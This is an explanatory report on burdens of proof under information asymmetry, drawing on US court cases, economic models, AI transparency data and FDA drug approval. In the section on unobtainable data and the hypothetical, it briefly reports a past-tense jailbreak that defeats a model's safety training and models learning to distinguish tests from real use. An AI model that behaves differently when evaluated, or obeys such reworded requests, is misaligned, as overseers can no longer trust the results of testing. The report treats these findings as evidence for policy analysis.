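# Who should bear the burden of proof when only the developer holds the safety data

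## What is a burden of proof, and what safety data does a developer hold?

A burden of proof is a rule about who loses a dispute when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. Courts apply one in every trial. Regulators also apply one, often without using the phrase, whenever they decide whether a company may sell a product or must recall it. The rule matters most under an information asymmetry, meaning that one side has, or can easily get, information that the other cannot get.

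Product safety is a standard example. The developer is the company that makes the product, such as a drug sponsor, vehicle manufacturer or AI laboratory. It has access to the product itself and holds nearly all of the safety data: test results, incident records, usage logs and design documents. An outside critic, meaning anyone without that access who says the product is unsafe, usually has only a few public incidents and the results of tests an ordinary customer could run.

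### The basic terms

The term "burden of proof" is confusing partly because lawyers long used it for two different duties, as Justice O'Connor noted in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a US Supreme Court decision about special education. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a court or regulator to consider a question. A patient who sues over a drug's side effects but offers no evidence that she took the drug does not meet this burden, so her case never goes to a jury. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If two equally credible experts disagree about why a car's brakes failed, an owner who bears the burden of persuasion loses.

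*Schaffer* illustrates this, because the same judge decided it both ways. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the school district's plan for his education. After a three-day hearing, the judge found the evidence close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the burden belonged to the district. The judge reconsidered, found the evidence exactly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden on whichever side seeks relief, here the parents. O'Connor thought that very few cases would end in such a tie. That is probably right when both sides can collect evidence. When one side cannot, the burden matters far more often, because the party that bears it loses the cases it has no means of proving as well as the ties.

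The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. A 60% probability that a heater caused a fire would satisfy a civil court, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but not a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prakken and Sartor point out in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* that the standard for the burden of production is much lower than either, and some lawyers put it at a "scintilla" of evidence.

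The default is what happens if nobody proves anything. A new prescription drug stays off the market, for example, while a new kitchen knife goes on sale. In a lawsuit, the burden of proof determines the default. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) explains that if nobody introduces evidence, the party with the burden loses, whether that is the plaintiff or the defendant.

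A presumption is a rule under which a decision-maker accepts one fact as true once someone has shown another. For example, a court may presume that a letter arrived once someone has shown that it was properly posted. Most presumptions are rebuttable, meaning that contrary evidence can overturn them. Macagno and Walton describe presumptions as practical devices for moving an argument forward when evidence is lacking.

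### Four meanings of "the burden is on the developer"

People who say the developer should bear the burden of proof may be making any of four demands, and a company could reasonably accept one and oppose another.

The mildest requirement is that the developer produce records. It complies by handing over its test results or incident reports, whatever they contain. Somebody else has to read them and make the case.

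Requiring the developer to convince a regulator is a much heavier demand. The developer must make an argument as well as disclose its files, and the regulator can refuse because the argument is weak, even if no critic has come forward. In some industries this takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Or the speaker may mean that the developer must rebut an accusation. The developer has nothing to rebut until a critic brings some evidence, but after that it risks losing if it stays silent. Prakken and Sartor call this a tactical burden. No law assigns it. It falls on whichever side would lose if no more evidence were brought, so it can pass back and forth. In their example, a plaintiff brings two witnesses who testify that the defendant accepted his offer. The defendant only has to make the court doubt the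 witnesses, not prove that she refused. A developer accused in an ordinary lawsuit can likewise win by raising doubt. If a legislature writes a presumption against the developer, doubt may no longer be enough.

The remaining possibility is that the developer loses if nobody knows whether the product is safe. Formally, this is the burden of persuasion described by its result, but it can apply without any duty to disclose files or argue first. The US Department of Labor once used such a rule for black lung benefits, which compensate coal miners for lung disease. O'Connor, in *Greenwich Collieries* (1994), described this "true doubt" rule, under which claimants still had to bring evidence but won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court struck the rule down. Applied to product safety, a similar rule would make the company bear the consequences of uncertainty that no amount of honest work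 on either side could remove.

### Four decisions

Where the burden lies also depends on what somebody is deciding. The table gives the usual starting points.

| Decision | Who makes it | What happens if nobody proves anything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to sell | A regulator, where the law requires approval | The product stays off the market |
| Compensation after harm | A court | The injured person bears the loss |
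| Removal from the market | A regulator or a court | The product stays on sale |
| Public belief about the product | Each buyer, journalist or voter | Nothing in particular; people can suspend judgement |

The same evidence can therefore support different outcomes without contradiction, because "unproven" means something different in each row. A regulator can refuse to approve a drug because the evidence that it is safe is weak, and a patient can go without compensation because the evidence that the drug caused their stroke is equally weak.

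Public belief differs from the other cases because no official has to rule and no deadline forces an answer. The philosophy paper *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* distinguishes an attitudinal burden, which requires people to have enough evidence for what they believe, from a dialectical burden, which requires them to give that evidence to others as part of a shared deliberation. A company with excellent secret tests may meet the attitudinal burden, so its engineers are entitled to think the product safe, but a customer who has never seen the tests has very little reason to agree. People also need more evidence when the stakes are higher, so someone for whom the product's failure would be disastrous needs more than someone who is merely curious.

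### What an AI developer knows that outsiders do not

The broadest survey of the AI case comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. They treat information asymmetry as a separate problem from the immaturity of the science. Even if researchers understood AI models perfectly, developers would still have information that governments and independent scientists lack:

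- what data the company used to train a model, and how it acquired and processed that data
- which safety problems came up during development
- how the model performed on the company's internal evaluations
- how more capable systems behave that the company uses internally and has not released
- how people use the product after release, including conversations with chatbots and AI companions, which independent researchers need if they are to study effects on users
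- how the company tests for and monitors emerging risks, and how well its precautions work

Training data bears directly on safety. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. An auditor who cannot see the data cannot check whether it was filtered. Bengio and colleagues also accept that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including intellectual property, competition and security. Outsiders cannot get round this secrecy by building their own copy, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) adds that the two sides also have unequal expertise, computing power and infrastructure.

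*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much companies publish. It scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no disclosure items. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. Some of that drop may come from changes in method, since the researchers rewrote many items and added companies they had not scored before. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, usage, and the effects of their models after release. They disclosed more about evaluations, though often without the detail an outsider would need to repeat them.

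### Withheld, ungenerated and unobtainable data

"The developer has the data" is only partly true, and it helps to separate three situations.

Developers hold some data that they could publish but don't. Wan and colleagues scored companies on what they disclose, including misuse incidents, how often they enforce their usage rules, and how much their models are used and for what purposes. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may want more documentation than consumers do, and a high score doesn't show that a model is safe. Still, technical necessity can't easily explain so wide a gap, and most of these companies could publish much more than they do.

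The developer could generate other data but has not. For example, a company may store every conversation its users have without ever having counted how many contain dangerous advice, though a few weeks' work might produce that count. Another example is train-test overlap, the extent to which a model's training data contained the questions in its tests, because such overlap would inflate the model's scores. None of the 13 companies disclosed their overlap adequately. An outsider cannot tell which of them measured it but did not disclose the result and which never measured it.

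Developers also lack some safety data because nobody can yet generate it. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot provide robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, of the kind mature safety-critical industries often require. Researchers often cannot trace why a given input led to a given output, and testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail. In one study, people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In another, researchers tuned models to sound warmer, and error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points while scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

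A duty to produce records covers only records that already exist, while a duty to persuade gives the company a reason to run a missing test, because it loses without the result. Neither duty helps when nobody can find the answer, and the outcome then depends on the default.

### A hypothetical: 40 examples and 10,000 transcripts

Suppose a critic has collected 40 public examples of an AI model giving dangerous advice. The developer has 10,000 transcripts from its internal tests, along with the logs of all use of the model, and nobody outside the company has seen either.

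If the examples are genuine, the critic can prove that the model has given such advice at least 40 times, but not how often it does so, because she does not know how many conversations there were. Forty cases would be one in 250 if there were 10,000 conversations, and one in 2.5 million if there were 100 million. The total number of cases is also unknown, since most people who get bad advice will not post it online. Trying the same prompts again would give her a failure rate for those prompts, but would not show how often real users type anything like them. She also cannot show what in the model's design caused the answers, or whether the company had already seen the problem in its own tests. As Cen and colleagues note, the developer may have updated or retired the model before anyone gets to examine it.

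The developer's position is stronger, but not as strong as it looks. In the best case for the company, none of the 10,000 transcripts contains dangerous advice. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, here 0.03%. The company can then be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%. Over 100 million conversations, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 30,000 dangerous answers. A test record with no failures is therefore compatible with the critic's 40 examples, and with thousands more that nobody has reported.

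The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what users ask and that the model behaves the same way in both settings. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and they warn that failing to find risks does not show that they are low.

The usage logs are the better evidence. The company can use them to look up the 40 conversations, check which version of the model produced them, and estimate the overall rate by grading a random sample. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million graded conversations without a single failure, and an automated grader that misses some dangerous answers would make that result unreliable. The logs also don't normally record what users did afterward, so the company can't use them to establish how many people came to harm.

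The developer cannot prove any of this to other people on its own. If it announces that dangerous answers are extremely rare, an outsider cannot check how it defined "dangerous", which conversations it sampled or who graded them. Anyone can inspect the critic's examples, but she chose them because they were bad, so they don't show how common such answers are. A rate that both sides could accept would need a random sample from the company's logs, drawn and graded by someone the company does not control.

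## Why should holding the evidence change who has to prove?

The developer in that example can look up most of what the critic wants to know, but that doesn't mean the developer should have to prove anything. Courts normally put the burden on whoever is asking for something, even when the other side knows far more. For example, an employer knows why it fired someone, but the employee still has to persuade the court that the reason was unlawful.

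People who want to shift the burden of proof to the developer make four main arguments. It is unfair to make someone prove what only their opponent knows. The developer can produce the evidence more cheaply. Releasing a dangerous product may do more damage than holding back a safe one. And developers will avoid running tests if ignorance protects them.

### Facts that only the other side knows

American courts have long accepted that a litigant should not ordinarily have to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". In *United States v. Denver & Rio Grande Railroad* (1903), the government sued a railway for taking timber from public land, and the railway said it had a licence to cut timber for construction and repair. The Supreme Court made the railway prove that it had cut the timber for those purposes, because otherwise the government would have had to prove that it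 had not, when the people who knew were the railway's own agents. In *Casey v. United States* (1928), the Court even allowed a law to put such a burden on criminal defendants, for facts that they know and the government cannot discover.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Campbell v. United States* (1961) concerned a bank robbery trial in which the government had the better information. A bank customer who had been there identified one of the defendants as a robber. Under cross-examination, he said an FBI agent had written down his account soon after the crime. A federal statute entitled the defence to any such statement, but the prosecutor said he had only the agent's typed report of the interview, which in his view did not qualify as one. The trial judge showed the report to the witness, who denied it was his statement, and then refused to give it to the defence. According to the report, the witness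 had been unable to describe one of the robbers.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge should have called the agent or made the government produce him. The government knew what was in the report, employed the agent who wrote it and could easily ask him what had happened to his notes. Other justices objected that the defence lawyers could have called the agent themselves.

*Campbell* is good authority for making the better-informed side bring evidence, but for little more, because the Court said the judge's inquiry was not a contest governed by burdens of proof or persuasion. By analogy, a judge could order a developer to hand over its test results, or to send the engineer who ran the tests. Whether the developer should also lose when the evidence is evenly balanced is a separate question.

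The U.S. Supreme Court faced that question in *Schaffer*, the special-education case in which the judge found the evidence exactly balanced. The parents argued that the school district should bear the burden of persuasion because it knew more. The Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it. According to the decision's official summary, other rules already ensured that parents had a realistic chance to get the evidence, and an expert to match the government's. Parents could examine all records about their child and obtain an independent evaluation. The district had to explain its decision in writing, including the options it had rejected, and before the hearing each side had to disclose the evaluations it would rely on. Parents who won could recover their lawyers' fees.

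Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, did not think these rights closed the gap. A school district knows what every school in the area offers and how similar children have done there, and the right to see one child's file doesn't give parents that knowledge. She also pointed out that districts trying to balance their budgets tend to favour cheaper options.

Both opinions help the critic of an AI model. On the majority's reasoning, she has a strong claim to shift the burden of proof to the developer as long as she has no access to the evidence. A legislature could weaken that claim by giving her the equivalent of what the parents had: the records, an independent evaluation and written reasons. On Ginsburg's reasoning, she might still need the shift afterwards, because reading ten thousand transcripts would teach her less than the developer learned by building the model and watching it in use.

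The fairness argument can't settle the matter alone, because it would apply to almost every lawsuit. A driver knows better than the pedestrian he hit how carefully he was driving. If superior knowledge were enough, defendants would nearly always bear the burden, and they rarely do. Courts often compromise by splitting the burden. In the employment example, a worker who shows that her employer treated her differently from similar colleagues can force the employer to produce evidence of a lawful reason, but she must still persuade the court. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Schaffer*, observed that no single principle decides all such cases.

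### The cost of producing evidence

The economists' argument is about cost, not fairness. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier ask which assignment of the burden of proof resolves a dispute with the least spending on evidence. By "burden of proof" they mean roughly the burden of production. Their basic model assumes that both sides know what the evidence shows, that the court sees either all of it or none, and that a party who could win by presenting it would find it worth the expense.

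If the critic bears the burden of proof, the developer has no reason to present evidence. If the evidence shows that the product is safe, the developer wins without presenting it, and if it shows danger, presenting it would only hurt the developer's case. The critic presents the evidence only if it shows danger. If the developer bears the burden instead, the developer presents the evidence only if it shows that the product is safe, and the critic presents nothing. Either way, only the side with the burden spends money on presenting evidence.

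The expected cost of putting the burden on the developer is therefore the probability that the product is safe, multiplied by the developer's cost of showing it. For the critic, it is the probability that the product is unsafe multiplied by her cost of showing that. The developer should bear the burden when

P(safe) × developer's cost < P(unsafe) × critic's cost.

Say it costs the developer 1 unit to produce the evidence and the critic 50.

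| Chance that the product is unsafe | Expected cost if the developer must prove | Expected cost if the critic must prove | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | Developer |
| 1% | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | Critic |

The choice changes when 1 in 51 products, or about 2%, are unsafe. Below that, the developer's fiftyfold cost advantage doesn't make up for how much more often it would have to pay. When 99 products in 100 are safe, a developer with the burden pays for proof in 99 disputes out of 100, almost always to confirm what everyone already expected, while a critic with the burden pays in only one.

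The relevant probability is the court's estimate after hearing what prompted the dispute, so a critic can change who has to prove with fairly modest evidence. Suppose the court starts at 1%, and the critic reports an incident that is five times as likely with an unsafe product as with a safe one. The odds of danger rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 4.8%, and it becomes cheaper to ask the developer for proof. Hay and Spier use the example of a surgical instrument left inside a patient. Careful surgeons almost never do this, so it is strong evidence of negligence, and courts often make the surgeon account for it. A failed operation is much weaker evidence, because careful surgeons have those too.

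The critic's cost of proof might be 50 times the developer's even though she can demand documents through discovery, the procedure that makes each side in a lawsuit hand over relevant evidence. Hay and Spier count the cost of discovery as part of the cost of proof. The developer usually knows which files matter, but the critic doesn't and may have to search them all, since she has no reason to believe the developer when it says that a file contains nothing useful.

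The model fits this report's problem less well than the arithmetic suggests. The critic doesn't know what the developer's evidence shows, and the court may not see all of it. Hay and Spier assume the court will, because if one side presents a misleading selection, the other will supply the rest. An outsider can't do that. Most importantly, the court in their model reaches the right answer whoever bears the burden, so only the expense is at stake. But if proof costs the critic more than she could win, she gives up, and an unsafe product stays on sale. The damage from that mistake may be much larger than any saving on lawyers and experts.

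### The cost of a wrong decision

A regulator deciding whether to allow a product can make two mistakes: refusing a safe one or releasing an unsafe one. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a safe product and *L* the loss from releasing an unsafe one, after subtracting any good it does. If the probability that the product is unsafe is *p*, the expected value of release is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. This is positive only when

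*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

Suppose a new home battery would bring $10 million in benefits if safe and a net loss of $190 million from fires if not. The threshold for refusing it is a 10/200, or 5%, chance of danger. At a 3% chance, the expected gain is $9.7 million and the expected loss is $5.7 million, so the regulator should allow the battery. At 8%, the figures are $9.2 million and $15.2 million, so the regulator should refuse it.

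Under the civil courts' ordinary standard, by contrast, a critic would have to show that the battery was more likely unsafe than safe. It would therefore stay on sale at a 40% chance of danger, with an expected net loss of $70 million. A 50% threshold is right only when the two mistakes are equally bad. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) compares an ordinary driving licence with a licence to drive vehicles carrying hazardous substances. An examiner should want much stronger evidence of safe driving for the second, even if the two applicants drive equally well. Doctors reason the same way when they suggest a harmless vitamin to a patient who probably won't benefit but wait for near certainty before a dangerous operation.

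Strictly speaking, this argument is about how much proof to require, not who should supply it. Kaplow says the default makes no difference to his analysis of permissions. Who holds the evidence matters because *p* changes only when someone produces evidence. If 10% of similar batteries are unsafe and nobody produces evidence about this one, *p* stays at 10% and the regulator should refuse it. Only the company has the test results that could bring *p* below the 5% threshold, so in practice the company has to supply the proof. If 10% of a type of kitchen gadget were defective, but a defect meant only a broken handle, the threshold might be 80% and the gadget could go on sale without proof from anyone.

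The formula's obvious weakness is that people will disagree about *B* and *L*. A company will usually estimate the benefits higher than its critics do. For a new technology, even an honest estimate of the loss may be wrong by a factor of ten. If the battery's *L* were $19 million instead of $190 million, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 34%. The calculation also treats the decision as final, but a regulator could allow a small trial and decide later.

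The formula also takes the product as given, and Kaplow's broader point is that a rule of proof changes what people do long before anyone applies it. It can discourage harmful products, which he calls deterrence, and good ones, which he calls chilling. If dangerous batteries rarely win approval, companies have less reason to develop them. But seeking approval costs money for safe batteries too, and some of those will fail. Suppose the testing needed to bring *p* below 5% costs $12 million, and a company expects to earn $8 million from the battery. It won't develop the battery, and the regulator will never learn that it discouraged a good product. Drug research works this way, since companies decide what to study knowing that they will need approval. In such mixed cases, Kaplow weighs deterrence and the harmful products kept off the market against chilling and the good products lost. He doesn't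 claim that the balance generally favours a stricter rule or a looser one.

The formula also doesn't carry over to lawsuits for compensation. A court deciding whether a company must pay for a past injury can't prevent that injury. Its decision affects safety mainly through what other companies expect to happen to them, so Kaplow considers only deterrence and chilling in those cases.

### The reward for not testing

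Deterrence depends on companies knowing, or finding out, whether their products are dangerous. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1997) argued that the ordinary burden of proof gives them a reason not to find out whether a chemical causes illnesses, such as cancer, that appear years after exposure. An injured person who sues the manufacturer must produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause that kind of illness, and loses if no such research exists.

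Usually only the manufacturer is likely to do safety research. Testing a single chemical for whether it causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s, more than most patients could pay, and the US government had tested only 308 substances by 1987. But a manufacturer that ran the tests might create the evidence that plaintiffs needed. Some courts protected companies that had done "state-of-the-art" research, but the protection was unreliable because it varied between states and plaintiffs could often choose where to sue. A company whose testing fell slightly short could lose its defence and then have its own results used against it in court.

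Suppose a test costs $3 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that would let past users win $100 million. Testing has an expected cost of $13 million, while not testing costs almost nothing as long as nobody else does the research. Customers don't correct this incentive, because most of them assume products are safe and won't pay extra for one with more safety studies.

The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. Wagner relies on a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, which found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals in commerce. The figure was 25% for drug ingredients, which generally had to be tested and approved, and 38% for pesticide ingredients. Drug companies have other reasons to study what their products do to the body, so the testing rules may not explain the whole difference.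 But the council also found that manufacturers had tested chemicals sold in large quantities no more often than those sold in small ones, which is hard to explain if companies were testing wherever the danger was greatest. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that the simplest safety facts were still missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce.

Disclosure rules can make things worse. A company that had to report bad results to the regulator could expect demands for more tests or restrictions on sales, while one with nothing to report was likely to be left alone. Wagner (2004) later added that when the stakes are high, companies will also spend money to discredit public research suggesting their activities are harmful. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), she argued that liability rules should require corporations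 to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning, as well as disclose what they know.

The argument is strongest for delayed harms that have many possible causes. If a heater catches fire, its owner can usually show what happened without a laboratory study, so the manufacturer gains little by not running one. Harm from an AI model could be of either kind. A user can save a transcript of dangerous advice, but showing that months of conversations with a chatbot worsen depression would require a study of many users, which the company has little reason to run.

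However, Sanchirico's economic analysis, *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008), concludes that in a dispute about how one party behaved, putting the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentives for good behaviour. On that view, the critic should have to prove that the developer was careless. But Sanchirico takes a contest over evidence as given, and Wagner complains that without testing there may be no evidence to contest. The two positions are compatible if the law first makes the developer run basic tests and then leaves the critic to prove her case from the results.

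Wagner's 1997 proposal works much like that. An injured person would have to show only a lack of minimal testing by the manufacturer (perhaps one or two short laboratory studies), normal exposure to the product, and a serious illness that the product might plausibly cause. The court would then presume that the product caused the illness, and the manufacturer would have to rebut the presumption. If the manufacturer had done the minimal tests, the injured person would bear the ordinary burden of proof. A manufacturer that had completed comprehensive tests, found a low risk and published the results would be immune from suit, even if later research showed that the product was harmful.

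Wagner would give industry five to ten years to prepare. She acknowledged that a company whose minimal tests produced a worrying result would have little legal reason to run more, since the burden of proof would already have returned to the plaintiff. The immunity would also leave some people injured by well-tested products without compensation.

### Can anyone prove that a product is safe?

A common objection is that nobody can prove a negative, so requiring a company to show that its product does not cause harm would be requiring the impossible.

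This is logically mistaken, since people prove negatives all the time. A blood test, for example, can show that a patient doesn't have a particular infection. Whether a fact is negative also has little bearing on who can prove it. In the timber case, the government would have had to prove a negative, while the railway needed only to show what it had done with the wood. In *Rossi v. United States*, a criminal case, the court likewise did not require prosecutors to prove a negative directly when the circumstances supported it and the defendant probably had documents that would disprove it if it were false. Similarly, under Wagner's proposal, the injured person alleges that the company did not run the basic tests, and the company can answer by producing the report.

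The objection is right about one kind of negative, because no finite amount of testing can show that a product will never harm anyone. Very small risks are also expensive to rule out. Wagner cites a calculation that showing, with 95% confidence, that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would require feeding and housing six million rodents, half of them exposed to the chemical, for up to two years. A law that required such proof would in effect ban the product. A legislature that doesn't intend a ban has to specify what the company must show, such as a failure rate below one in a thousand, in a stated use, at a stated level of confidence. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that takes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure.

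A related objection is that a burden of proof cannot create evidence that science is unable to supply. Wagner answers by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Some is preventable, because the tests exist and nobody has run them. The National Research Council had identified 33 laboratory tests for assessing a chemical's dangers, and thought that 11 could be enough where people had little exposure to it. Other uncertainty comes from what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called "trans-scientific" questions, which people can ask of science but science cannot answer. For example, researchers often can't determine how closely a rat's response to a small dose predicts a human's, because they can't ethically give people suspected poisons.

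Putting the burden on the developer can reduce only preventable uncertainty, so somebody still has to bear the rest. For a decision about release, the error-cost formula implies that the product should stay off the market if *p* is still above the threshold after all the feasible tests, however honest the company has been. For compensation, Wagner would let the outcome depend on the company's earlier testing. A manufacturer that had skipped the basic tests would bear the burden of proof on the unanswerable questions as well as the answerable ones, and would often lose. One that had tested thoroughly and found little risk would not have to pay for a danger that nobody could have discovered.

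## How does drug approval make the manufacturer prove safety?

American drug law is the standard example of putting the burden of proof on the developer. Before a company can sell a new drug, it must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. If the evidence falls short, the FDA keeps the drug off the market, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

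### How the default changed

Congress adopted this rule in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937, more than 100 people died after taking a medicine that a company had dissolved in a poisonous solvent and never tested for safety. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to submit safety tests before selling a new drug. But unless the FDA objected, an application took effect automatically, normally after 60 days, and the company could sell the drug.

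Thalidomide showed how fragile that arrangement was. The sedative caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by repeatedly telling the company its application was incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Meanwhile, the company had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, which the law barely regulated.

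The 1962 amendments reversed the default, so that a drug now needs the FDA's actual approval. They also made companies prove that their drugs work. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973) explains that the FDA must refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, and must withdraw earlier approvals on the same ground. Companies therefore had to defend drugs they had been selling for years, such as Protamide, a shingles treatment the FDA had approved in 1944 on evidence of safety alone. In a case about that drug, Judge Wright wrote that the amendments placed the burden of coming forward with evidence of effectiveness on the drug companies.

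### From the first human trial to the application

A company first tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug in people, and may begin those tests 30 days later unless the agency orders it to wait. At this stage the company can still proceed by default, which is easier to justify when only a few volunteers who have agreed to the risk will take the drug.

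Human testing normally has three phases. Phase 1 usually gives the drug to 20 to 80 people to find out how the body handles it and what doses they can tolerate. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients for signs that it works and for common side effects. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.

When the company then applies for approval, the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section requires it to submit "full reports of investigations" into whether the drug is safe and effective, so it can't submit only the studies that went well. The FDA has to find substantial evidence of effectiveness, which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works as claimed. The agency has traditionally wanted two such trials, but it can accept one.

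A regulator needs to see every trial to judge how strong the evidence is. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in any one trial. If the company runs two trials, the chance that both succeed is 0.025², or one in 1,600. If it runs ten and shows the FDA only the best two, the chance that at least two succeed is about one in 40. The same two reports would then be far weaker evidence, and a regulator who didn't know about the other eight trials couldn't tell.

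### When the FDA must refuse

Section 505(d) of the Act lists the grounds on which the FDA must refuse an application. The eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, gives them in similar words. Four of them concern safety and effectiveness:

- The company has not run adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe.
- The results show that the drug is unsafe, or do not show that it is safe.
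- The FDA has too little information to decide whether the drug is safe.
- Substantial evidence that the drug works is lacking.

Only half of the second ground for refusal requires any sign of danger. If a company has tested a pill for only two weeks but wants to sell it for daily use over many years, the FDA can refuse it even if every patient in the trial stayed healthy. This removes much of the reward for ignorance that Wagner found in the chemical industry, because a drug company that skips an obvious test can't sell its drug. The words "reasonably applicable" limit the duty to tests that exist, so the company doesn't have to rule out every conceivable harm.

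Whether a drug is legally safe depends on its benefits as well as its harms. A cancer drug that makes patients' hair fall out and damages their immune systems can be safe if it keeps enough of them alive, but the same drug would be unsafe as a treatment for headaches. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to use a structured framework for weighing benefits against risks, but didn't change the criteria for approval. If a drug has no benefit, the error-cost formula makes any chance of harm unacceptable.

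### Who must prove what after approval

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA has to act first. Section 505(e) allows it to withdraw approval on safety grounds if new evidence, considered together with the old, "shows that such drug is not shown to be safe", as reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938). The agency doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous, but it does need new evidence that undermines the earlier finding.

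A case about cattle, decided under a section worded almost the same as the one for human drugs, shows how much evidence the FDA needs before a manufacturer must prove that an approved drug is safe. Farmers implanted pellets of DES, a synthetic hormone, in the animals' ears to make them gain weight faster. DES can cause cancer, but early tests had found no residue in meat from animals with implants. In 1973 a more sensitive test, using radioactive tracers, found residues 120 days after implantation, and the FDA withdrew its approval without a hearing. Judge Leventhal (1974), in *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*, set the order aside. Before the manufacturers had to prove safety, the FDA had to offer some evidence that ordinary pellets caused the residues and that residues of that kind and amount might be harmful. The manufacturers could dispute this evidence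 without safety tests of their own, for example by arguing that impurities in the specially made test pellets had caused the residues.

In the terms used earlier, the FDA has a burden of production and the company keeps the burden of persuasion. Under the rules for formal hearings in the eCFR, whoever contests a withdrawal must establish that the drug is safe, effective or both. The company must also hand over the factual documents in its main files on the disputed issues, whether they help or hurt its case, and it loses its right to a hearing if it doesn't make a good-faith effort to comply. A company with nothing to submit may not get a hearing at all. The U.S. Supreme Court described a maker of citrus bioflavonoid products that offered no adequate studies of effectiveness, and the FDA then withdrew its approvals.

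An outsider can petition the FDA to begin this process, but the drug normally stays on sale until it ends. The eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* makes an exception for an "imminent hazard" to public health, which allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to suspend approval immediately and give the company an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. The "imminent hazard" test is hard to meet, and it doesn't help with a drug whose main fault is that it probably doesn't work.

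### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. Its history shows that the burden of proof can greatly affect what happens to a drug, but that the effect can be slow.

The first trial, which ran from 1999 to 2002, randomly assigned 463 American women to Makena or a placebo. According to the FDA's *Presentation by the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, 37% of the women on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55% of those on placebo. However, the researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 37% to 25%, so the treated women did only as well as the researchers expected untreated women to do. The trial also didn't show that the babies were healthier, which was the purpose of delaying birth.

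When the company first applied for approval of Makena in 2006, the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that a drop in births before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for babies' health. The agency approved the drug on the third attempt, in February 2011, through accelerated approval. For serious conditions, this procedure lets a company rely on an intermediate result that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, usually if it runs another trial to confirm that benefit.

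The second trial was nearly four times as large, with 1,708 women in nine countries, and it found nothing.

| Outcome | First trial: Makena | First trial: placebo | Second trial: Makena | Second trial: placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

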